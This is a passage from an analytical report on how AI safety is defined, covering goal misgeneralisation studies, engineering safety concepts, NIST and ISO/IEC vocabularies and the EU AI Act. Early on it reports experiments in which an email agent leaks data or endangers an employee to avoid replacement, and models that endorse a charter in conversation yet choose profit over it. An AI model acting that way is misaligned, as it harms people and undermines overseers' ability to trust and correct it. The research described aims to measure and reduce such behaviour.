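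These goals tend to be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some of them in two stages with a different target in each. Every agent then chose between pairs of objects, including many it had never seen. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. In agents trained in two stages, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Designers could easily guess wrong about which feature an agent has learned to pursue.

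The same problem is harder to see in language models, which can learn different values from identical examples of behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to favour affordable options in art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

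Li and colleagues used this as a remedy by teaching models the reasons for good behaviour before showing them examples of it. They tested it on scenarios in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee to prevent its replacement. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another.

A few contrary examples can largely undo this kind of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model decide which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. The model had trained on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. It was then given 8,192 examples in which the ship favoured by the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed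 the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so an interviewer could not have told them apart. Another model, which learned by trial and error, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning before choosing the more profitable ship. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use different methods from theirs. Still, the result fits well with CoinRun, where the few examples that separated the two goals also had a disproportionately large effect.

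In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case. They taught a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions marked A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but its accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Real systems don't contain such clearly separated characters, but the experiment shows that a model's score can rise in training while its performance elsewhere collapses completely, even though it keeps the underlying ability.

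None of these agents is strictly a counterexample to the claim that a dependable system is safe. If robustness means continuing to do what the designers want, an agent that ignores a coin because somebody has moved it isn't robust. But it would pass every robustness test that changed the enemies, obstacles and scenery but left the coin where it was. Goal misgeneralisation therefore counts against the premise that ordinary work on accuracy and robustness prevents harm, because that work can leave a wrong goal unchanged and make the agent better at pursuing it.

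### Safe systems with unreliable parts

The converse claim, that a system must be accurate, reliable, secure and robust to be safe, has simpler counterexamples. *Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, borrows one from Leveson. An engineer worried about a tank of flammable gas can make its walls thicker, so that it bursts less often. But when a thicker tank bursts, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion is worse. Suppose thin walls burst once in 100 years and cause £1 million of damage, while thick walls burst once in 200 years and cause £5 million. The thicker tank is twice as reliable, but its average damage is £25,000 a year instead of £10,000, because halving *f* in the formula doesn't offset a fivefold increase in *M*.

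A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high is a better solution, because it makes the tank safe even with the thinner, less reliable walls. The textbook recommends treating every machine-learned model like those walls, as a part that will eventually fail. It even suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running product, so that its developers have to make the rest of the system cope with them.

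The valve, like any guard, has to work, but it is simple enough to test. Extra protective parts can also cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe one at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They consider it more effective to eliminate hazards, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Similarly, an AI agent with no access to a bank account can't pay the wrong person, however badly it works.

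A system can also be safe because it stops often. A delivery robot, for example, might stop whenever it detects something unfamiliar within two metres, then wait for a person to restart it. Suppose it stops 30 times a day, mostly because of leaves, and delivers half its parcels late, but has never touched anyone. This robot is inaccurate, unreliable and not robust in Leslie's sense, but it doesn't endanger pedestrians.

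This works only where stopping is harmless. A robot that stops on a level crossing is in danger and may endanger a train, and a machine that pumps a patient's blood during surgery can't safely stop at all. Systems like these almost have to be reliable to be safe. With human operators, though, reliability doesn't always improve safety. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring their procedures, which is unreliable behaviour by definition, while the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to an accident by following their training.

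### Freedom from unacceptable risk

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) offers a rival definition of AI safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, adapts this from older engineering definitions based on the assumption that complex technology is rarely completely safe. Because the definition doesn't mention malfunction, it covers harm from AI systems whether or not they work properly.

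The words "use of AI" refer to the system in its *context*. For a hospital that uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, this includes other software, the equipment, the building, the staff, and the politics of the health service. If managers bought the system because they were short of nurses, nobody may have time to check its rankings. Habli also counts the assumptions and stereotypes in the training data as a kind of internal context, because a model retains them wherever it is used.

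*Causation* can be direct, as when software steers a car, or indirect, as when a nurse follows a bad ranking. It can also begin long before the harm occurs. Habli gives the example of a language model that makes an unsafe recommendation for a medicine because of marketing material in its training data. Investigators would struggle to trace this cause, which makes it harder to prevent such harm or hold anyone responsible for it.

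Safety engineers have traditionally defined *harm* as physical injury and damage to property, and have more recently added psychological and environmental harm. Some writers on AI also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy. Habli regards these as serious whether they belong to safety or to ethics more broadly, and asks engineers to account for them where they are causally relevant. Some harm does not count against safety, such as a surgeon's incision, which injures the patient on purpose but is justified by the expected benefit.

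*Risk* is technically the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. If the ranking system places a heart attack too low once in 10,000 patients, and one such mistake in 20 is fatal, it causes one death in 200,000 patients. Habli warns against treating such a figure as an objective fact, since it depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how nurses will use the rankings.

Whether the risk is *acceptable* depends on who is asked and what else is at stake. Patients might accept one death in 200,000 if faster treatment saves ten others, but refuse it if the only benefit is a smaller wage bill. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Dulac and colleagues call questions about how much risk to accept "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, because scientists can inform the answers but can't settle them.

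Finally, nobody can be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, so the claim comes with a degree of *confidence*. The confidence depends on how well the protective measures work and on what remains unknown. Habli recommends safety cases as a way to set out the reasons for that confidence.

Habli's definition classifies most of the earlier cases sensibly. The delivery robot is safe, and the hospital that loses its "unclear" patients is not. Whether the betting model is safe depends on whether ruinous debts count as harm, which is at least the right question to argue about. The fraudulent letters are harder to classify. They fit the definition's wording because they cause harm through the use of AI, but Habli goes on to class harm that somebody causes intentionally and maliciously as a "security event". Security in the older sense wouldn't cover the letters either, because the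 fraudster doesn't violate the language model's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If misuse is treated as a security problem, and security means protecting only the system, then neither field covers misuse.

The definition is also hard to apply. Habli acknowledges that nobody can estimate very well how likely a general-purpose model is to cause harm, partly because companies that use it often can't inspect its training data. A developer can at least measure how often a model gives correct answers on a test. This practical advantage is one reason to consider whether the four-part definition can be defended against the objections.

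### What it costs to defend the four-part definition

One defence is that the 2004 taxonomy already counts a bad specification as a cause of failure. On that account, the Mars Polar Lander did fail, because its instructions were wrong. Avizienis and colleagues also allow a specification to require safeguards against dangerous conditions, so it can include Leveson's constraints. Much of the disagreement is then about the word "failure", which Leveson judges by the stated requirements and Avizienis and colleagues judge by the intended function.

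A tester can compare a system with its written requirements before release, but people may notice a faulty specification only after an accident. If every accident proves that the specification was inadequate, then no reliable system ever has an accident, but only because a system that has one is no longer called reliable. That makes the claim true by definition, so it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to switch a system on. The defence also doesn't explain CoinRun, where the reward was correct, unless the training data counts as part of the specification, as it does for Delseny and colleagues.

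Another defence is that designers rarely want to hurt people, so a system that operates as they intend will be harmless as well as accurate. The owners of the chemical plant, for example, presumably did not intend to poison their neighbours. This is a natural reading of Leslie's "in accordance with its designers' expectations", and it would deal with all three cases: the lander, the plant and the misgeneralised goals.

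The definition fails when the designers intend the harm or don't mind it, because it considers only their intentions and not those of the people who suffer. The betting company wants its customers to bet more. A fraudster who builds a model to write fraudulent letters intends every one of them, and if the model performs well, it fully meets the definition. The plant's owners may know about the pollution and have decided to accept it.

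Defenders could appeal to someone else's intentions. Users' intentions won't work, because the fraudster may be a user rather than a designer. The intentions of everyone affected are more promising, but they conflict. The plant's neighbours want no pollution, while its workers want to keep their jobs. A patient near the bottom of the emergency list may want a different ranking from the patient at the top. Somebody has to decide which of these wishes the system should respect. Defenders could also appeal to what designers *ought* to intend, but the claim that designers ought not to intend unacceptable harm relies on the idea of acceptability that Habli's definition makes explicit.

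Both defences widen the meaning of "malfunction" to include any use that does unacceptable harm, which makes *W* zero in the formula. The argument is then valid, but a developer can no longer measure *f* by testing alone and must first decide which outcomes are harmful, to whom, and how much harm is acceptable.

The most defensible position is to drop the definition and keep the four qualities as evidence of safety. This agrees with ordinary practice, since nobody would board an aircraft whose software crashed every hour. Defenders then need a separate account of safety, and have to explain in each case how strong the evidence is. A low failure rate is good evidence of safety if most of the harm would come from malfunctions, and weak evidence otherwise. For a tool used mainly by fraudsters, a low failure rate is evidence of danger. The hospital can quite easily show that its diagnostic model's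 low failure rate is good evidence of safety, because a correct diagnosis seldom hurts anybody.

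## How standards bodies and European law define a safe AI system

If accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are only evidence of safety, then safety needs a separate definition, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) offers one. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size or sector that design, build or use AI systems. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Three of them ("valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient") correspond roughly to Leslie's definition, and the other four concern accountability, explanation, privacy and fairness.

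NIST's framework includes all four of Leslie's objectives, but not as parts of safety. It puts accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", groups security with resilience, and lists safety separately.

### Reliability as the base

NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base under the other characteristics. The delivery robot that stops for every leaf is unreliable and therefore untrustworthy. It is less clear whether the robot is also unsafe. NIST defines safety only in terms of danger, and this robot endangers nobody, but the diagram's placement of safety above reliability suggests that an unreliable system cannot be safe. The definition seems the better guide, since NIST describes reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, not for safety.

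NIST, following the quality standard ISO 9000, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A hospital can validate its diagnostic model in this sense, but the developer of a general-purpose model first has to choose a use to validate it for.

NIST recommends supporting an accuracy claim by reporting false positives and false negatives, using realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and showing that the results hold outside the training conditions. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model outside its training conditions. NIST also recommends measuring how well people and the system work together, since doctors may ignore a model that raises too many false alarms.

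In its framework, NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they did in the image classifiers that Bunzel compared. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If so, excellent accuracy can't make up for poor security, but a team may gain by giving up some of a strength to repair a weakness. Suppose a hospital rates its model 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for interpretability. A simpler model rated 7 and 5 would be more trustworthy, despite its lower total, because its lowest rating is higher. NIST supplies no such scale. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and acknowledges that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it.

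### Safety under defined conditions

NIST takes most of its definitions from TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In that vocabulary, a system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

This definition doesn't mention malfunction, so it handles Leveson's cases well. Under it, the Mars Polar Lander was unsafe even though its legs and software met their requirements, and so is the hospital that loses its "unclear" patients. But the definition sets no limit on acceptable danger, so on a strict reading no car is safe, because driving always puts someone at some risk.

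Someone also has to define the conditions. The robot's manufacturer might define them as dry pavements in daylight. If the robot then rolls onto a level crossing at night, what happens there does not count against its safety. The manufacturer could also make the robot "safer" by shortening the list of conditions, without changing the robot. Limiting the conditions is sensible, since no engineer can vouch for a machine in every possible place, and the Ministry of Defence limits its claims of reliability in the same way. Narrower conditions protect people if something keeps the machine within them, but the definition doesn't require such a safeguard.

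Robustness covers a wider range of conditions. TS 5723 defines it as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", and NIST extends it to uses that nobody initially anticipated. NIST adds that a robust system should "minimize potential harms to people if it is operating in an unexpected setting". Harm on the level crossing therefore falls under robustness in this framework, and an auditor who read only the part on safety would miss it.

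NIST's account of robustness combines Leslie's idea of continuing to perform accurately with CSET's idea of staying within safe limits. These can conflict when, for example, a new analyser sends the diagnostic model unfamiliar readings, and the model could either go on diagnosing or refer the patients to a doctor. NIST doesn't rank these responses directly, but its position favours referral because it gives priority to minimising harm and accepts that people may have to intervene where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

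Resilience covers some of the same cases as robustness. NIST, adapting TS 5723, defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events and changes, or can keep its functions and degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. A robot that moved off the crossing and waited beside it would show both robustness and resilience.

### The framework's revision

NIST is revising the framework and had not published a new version by early December 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these subjects appears in the definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness or safety, so NIST can follow the instruction without changing those definitions, though it may change them for other reasons.

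NIST's plans for related guidance suggest that it will keep the definitions for now. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a guide for operators of critical infrastructure that will use the characteristics as the framework defines them. One example is software that monitors a plant and is itself monitored for changes that take it outside the conditions in which engineers have verified it. The phrase "under defined conditions" does not include this check. Another example is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also want to reconcile the definitions that AI developers and infrastructure engineers use, and they invite both groups to report confusing terms.

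The framework has kept its name despite the presidential order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated the next day, has the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*

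### Differences between the ISO and IEC wordings

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary of AI, defines robustness almost as TS 5723 does, but with "any circumstances" in place of "a variety of circumstances". Taken literally, no system could meet the "any" requirement. No pedestrian detector works with paint over its lens, and Hornischer proved that even a modest demand for unchanging verdicts can rule out every useful model. "A variety" is too weak, because a system that maintained its performance only in rain and sunshine would satisfy it. Both definitions specify that the level of performance should stay stable, but whoever applies them has to add the range of changes and the tolerance that Freiesleben and Grote consider necessary.

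ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, gives a second definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The wording comes from IEC 61508, a series of standards on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly when needed. Harm here means physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment.

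Habli's definition uses "unacceptable" where this one uses "not tolerable", but the two terms mean nearly the same thing, because ISO/IEC calls a risk tolerable if people accept it in the circumstances, given what current technology can achieve. The main difference is that Habli wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. If a factory's managers accept a risk that its workers don't know about, the ISO/IEC wording leaves open whether the risk is tolerable.

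Engineers have several rules for drawing the line, and three of them appear in the technical report's list of abbreviations:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires a company to go on reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces.
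- MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", starts from the natural death rate in the healthiest age group and allows a new system to add only a small fraction to it.

A driverless car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass GAMAB, but Herbert Diess thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would not satisfy the public.

Neither definition of safety covers the betting company's model well. Debt and betting losses are neither physical injuries nor property damage, so the model counts as safe unless the debts damage the customers' health.

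| Term | Source | Wording | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | TS 5723 | Closeness of results "to the true values or the values accepted as being true" | Who accepts the values, and how close is close enough |
| Reliability | TS 5723 | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | The requirements, the time and the conditions |
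| Robustness | TS 5723 | Ability to maintain a level of performance under "a variety of circumstances" | Which circumstances, and how much performance may vary |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 22989 | The same, under "any circumstances" | A limit on "any" |
| Resilience | NIST, adapted from TS 5723 | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or degrading "safely and gracefully" | What counts as graceful |
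| Safety | TS 5723 | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions" | The conditions, and how much danger is too much |
| Safety | IEC 61508-4, in TR 5469 | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Which risks are tolerable, and to whom |
| Functional safety | IEC 61508-4, in TR 5469 | The part of safety that depends on safety-related systems and other protective measures working correctly | The hazards to protect against |

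### Functional safety and three uses of AI

A factory press can crush a worker's hand. The IEC 61508 series recommends three steps for reducing such a risk, in order of priority. Designers should first try to make the press harmless, for example by leaving a gap too narrow for a hand. If they can't, they should add guards and protective devices, such as a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand interrupts one of its beams. The last step is to provide warnings and instructions for the people who use the press.

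Functional safety belongs to the second step. In the standard's terms, the press is the "equipment under control", and the light curtain and its electronics are a "safety-related system". Stopping the press is a "safety function", which brings the press to a safe state when a particular hazardous event threatens. A press with a narrow gap may need no functional safety, and even a perfect light curtain does not protect anyone from the noise.

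Reliability and safety are more closely linked in protective functions than almost anywhere else. A light curtain that fails to detect a hand fails to protect the worker, so making it more reliable directly reduces injuries. False alarms only slow production, unless someone gets annoyed enough to switch the curtain off. A four-part definition like Leslie's therefore suits a protective function much better than a betting model.

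The technical report covers three uses of AI:

- *AI inside a safety function.* A camera and a neural network replace the light curtain and stop the press when they detect a hand.
- *Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls.* An AI system runs the press, and an ordinary light curtain can stop it.
- *AI as a tool for developing safety functions.* An AI system helps to write the program that runs the light curtain.

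The second use is the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and engineers can assess the light curtain by established methods. The third use doesn't need AI when the press runs, so engineers can review and test the finished program. They still have to catch any mistakes the AI system made, including mistakes about the light curtain's purpose.

Putting AI inside the safety function is the hardest of the three to justify. ISO/IEC points out that it is difficult to explain why a learned function behaves as it does or to guarantee its performance. If the training data lack an important case, the model will get it wrong. Adding more observations can make this worse, because the model may fit common cases at the expense of rare but real ones. For example, a network trained on thousands of gloved hands might get worse at recognising a bandaged one. If the network keeps learning in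 use, its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested.

IEC 61508 would class such a mistake as a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. A relay that wears out fails more or less by chance, so a spare will probably still work. But a network that cannot recognise a bandaged hand will miss it again the next day, and so will an identical second network. The technical report therefore includes remedies besides making the AI component more reliable, such as diverse components, mechanisms that detect trouble and switch to something else, and a supervisor that keeps the system within safe limits.

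ISO/IEC expects engineers to assess both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A worker who reaches around the light curtain to clear a jam is misusing the press, but the designers have to plan for it. They might not plan for it if they defined safety only as the press operating as they expect.

A technical report gives information rather than requirements. The planned successor, a series of technical specifications with the same title (TS 22440), was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

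### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024. Its Article 15 reads much like a four-part definition, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain European product laws and needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes remote biometric identification and some uses in the justice system.

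*Article 15*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, contains the article's five paragraphs and a summary that is not legally binding.

**Paragraph 1** requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle. It lists consistency instead of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency between repeated attempts at a task, whereas the Act requires it over months and years. A system can be consistent on one measure but not on another. When illness becomes rarer, for instance, the hospital's diagnostic model keeps its accuracy but loses most of its precision.

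**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking organisations to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. The omission is understandable, since a failure rate measured in tests is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an attacker who can choose the inputs.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. It sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. If 90 per cent of the test patients were healthy, a provider could declare 90 per cent accuracy for a model that labels every patient healthy. The declaration still helps buyers, who can ask why the provider chose accuracy over recall, the share of sick patients the model identifies.

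Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. This sounds stricter than the "appropriate level" in the first paragraph. For example, adding another backup computer is nearly always possible, but it may not be appropriate for a system that sorts job applications. The article doesn't explain how the two standards relate.

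The same paragraph suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. Backups help less when they have learned the same mistake as the main system. A fail-safe plan also needs a safe state to fall back on, which a machine pumping blood during surgery doesn't have.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs. The diagnostic model has a similar problem, because early treatment can make a correct alarm look like a false one in the records. But the rule does not clearly apply to that model, because engineers retrain it from time to time and it doesn't learn while in use.

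**Paragraph 5** requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, such as a landlord who tampers with the council's inspection records. Measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and where appropriate they must address poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The paragraph does not cover a fraudster who pays for a language model and asks it for letters, because the fraudster exploits no vulnerability, or OpenAI's agents, because they were not third parties to OpenAI.

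The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate European law, sets security rules for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of that law also counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and it does not mention harm. The Act, whose stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, also sets requirements for these systems on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. European law therefore treats the three properties in Article 15 as necessary but not sufficient for a high-risk system, and requires them only where the possible harm is serious enough to put a system in that category.

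### What counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. One of its aims was to clarify "safety component", because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

- *Purpose.* The provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people, or to property.
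- *Failure.* Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

The amendment excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever else it is for.

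Lifts are among the products the Act covers, and three possible components show how the tests work.

| Component | Purpose | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops the doors closing on people | To prevent injuries | The doors may trap somebody | Yes, by purpose and by failure |
| Program that decides where empty lifts wait | To shorten queues | People wait longer | No |
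| Program that adjusts the braking to save energy | To reduce electricity use | The lift may stop violently | Yes, by failure |

The failure test is needed because the provider determines a system's intended purpose. Under the purpose test alone, a manufacturer could describe the braking program as an energy saver and avoid the requirements for high-risk systems.

Neither the new definition nor the exclusion specifies whether to apply the failure test to a component with its guards or without them. Suppose the lift also has a conventional mechanism that takes over whenever the braking program malfunctions. The program's failure would endanger nobody unless the mechanism failed too. Counting the guards would reward manufacturers for adding them, but ignoring them would be more cautious, since the program and the guard might fail together.

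A smaller difficulty is that the definition includes danger to property, but the limit on the exclusion mentions only health and safety. Under a literal reading, an AI system used purely for convenience is not a safety component if its failure could wreck a customer's furniture but hurt no one.

The failure test also covers only the harm that results when a component goes wrong. A talking toy might contain software designed to keep a child playing for as long as possible. This software would probably not be a safety component, because the toy harmlessly goes quiet if it fails, even though the child may lose sleep when it works as designed.

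Another part of the law covers systems that cause harm without malfunctioning. The amendment bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system that is intended for this, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and whose design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Reliability counts against a system here, because users can depend on output they can reproduce. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

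### Machinery and the new dates

A safety component does not always fall under Article 15. A neural network that stops the factory press is plainly meant to prevent injuries, but the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where most requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the European law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

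Some product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, remain under the Act's main regime. For these, the Commission can limit particular requirements of the Act where the product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Until it does, a manufacturer of medical software can't be sure how much of Article 15 it will have to follow.

The amendment also postponed the requirements, so Article 15 is not yet binding. The requirements will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later.

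Many systems released before those dates will be exempt from the requirements unless their designs change significantly afterwards. If a system is intended for use by a public authority, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It will be hard to judge whether a change to a trained model's design is significant. For example, retraining a pedestrian detector may leave its code and stated purpose the same but alter its response to any image.

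### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Union officially recognises. When a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards will therefore do much to determine what an "appropriate level" of accuracy is in practice.

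The Commission asked for accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The standards bodies first planned to cover both in Part 2 of a standard numbered 18229. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes this plan, which dates from May 2025.

By July 2026 Part 2 had a different subject. Portail Qualité listed Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, two days after the Annex III requirements would have taken effect under the old timetable, DIN recorded the start of a new Part 4 on accuracy and also recorded a Part 5 on robustness, splitting what had been one document into two.

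The renumbering has left some confusing references. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a later page about Part 2, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract is about transparency. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, is meant to help companies until the harmonised standards are ready. It directs them to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness, but Part 2 now covers transparency. The agency plans to update the guide.

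Other standards are further along. The one on quality management came out in 2026. In May, CEN/CENELEC sent two drafts to their national members for comment, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the second of which covers cybersecurity. The scope of the cybersecurity draft, as StandICT.eu summarises it, repeats the list of attacks in Article 15 almost word for word.

The standards on accuracy and robustness may not be ready by December 2027, when the requirements for Annex III uses begin. DIN's pages give two starting dates for Part 2, in May and September 2025, and a draft date of January 2027, which is 16 to 20 months from start to draft. At that pace, drafts of Parts 4 and 5 would appear between December 2027 and April 2028 and would still have to go through comments and approval. The committee might work faster this time, since it can presumably reuse material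 from the combined document and may have spent part of its time on Part 2 changing the subject of that part.

Even finished standards may not specify what a provider should test. In November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* criticised the planned standards for staying too general, although the Commission recognised in its request that providers need a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. StandICT.eu likewise describes the new part on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". A general standard can require the hospital's supplier to name a metric, a range of conditions and a tolerance, but it can hardly set the recall a sepsis model must reach, because the right figure depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms the staff can handle.

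*Lost in Vagueness* proposes supplementing the general standard with layers for particular uses, kinds of data and kinds of model. The amendment moves in that direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the individual product laws. For medical software, such a standard could specify which changes in patients, laboratories and equipment a manufacturer must test.

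## Ethical definitions of safety

Ethical definitions of safety start from questions that a general standard can't settle, such as how many missed cases are acceptable in a sepsis model. They are based on a duty to protect the people a system might harm, and they treat accuracy and reliability as ways of fulfilling that duty.

If safety is a matter of performance, a hospital can show that its diagnostic model is safe by comparing the model's diagnoses with the correct ones. If safety comes from a duty to prevent harm, it also has to find out which patients the model misdiagnoses, what happens to them, and whether the hospital could reasonably have done more to protect them. The hospital may have to stop using a model that performs as specified. Only people and organisations can have such a duty, so someone has to decide whether the supplier, the hospital or the doctor is responsible.

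### One requirement among several

In Europe, the best-known ethical definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the group's seven requirements for trustworthy systems. One is "technical robustness and safety", and the others concern human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The group links technical robustness to the prevention of harm, one of the four ethical principles behind its list.

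PANELFIT, a European research project on data ethics and law, lists the four components of technical robustness and safety:

- resilience to attack and security
- a fallback plan and general safety
- accuracy
- reliability and reproducibility

These are close to Leslie's accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. The main additions are the fallback plan and reproducibility, meaning that a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. The group also wants developers to protect people's physical and mental integrity. An app that reliably made its users anxious could therefore breach the requirement without malfunctioning.

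The Commission's summary calls these technical qualities "the only way" to minimise and prevent unintentional harm as well. That is too strong, since the delivery robot that stops for every leaf is unreliable but hurts nobody. The claim also covers only unintentional harm. If a betting company intends its customers to lose more money, any objection has to rest on another requirement, such as the one on society's well-being.

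Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, restates the expert group's requirement more briefly. It covers robustness when problems occur, resilience against people who try to alter a system for unlawful use, and minimal unintended harm. It leaves out accuracy, which the Act requires separately in Article 15.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, has a shorter definition, in which safety risks are unwanted harms and security risks are vulnerabilities to attack. It calls for both to be addressed throughout a system's life to protect people, the environment and ecosystems. It includes less technical detail than the European guidelines, but does call for better training and validation of models on good data. "Unwanted" leaves open whose wishes count, since a betting company wants its customers to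 lose and the customers don't. Safety and security are one of UNESCO's ten principles, and fairness, privacy and human oversight come under others.

*Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, one of the OECD's five principles, requires AI systems to function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse includes a fraudster asking a language model for fake hospital letters. The definition doesn't specify what makes a risk unreasonable.

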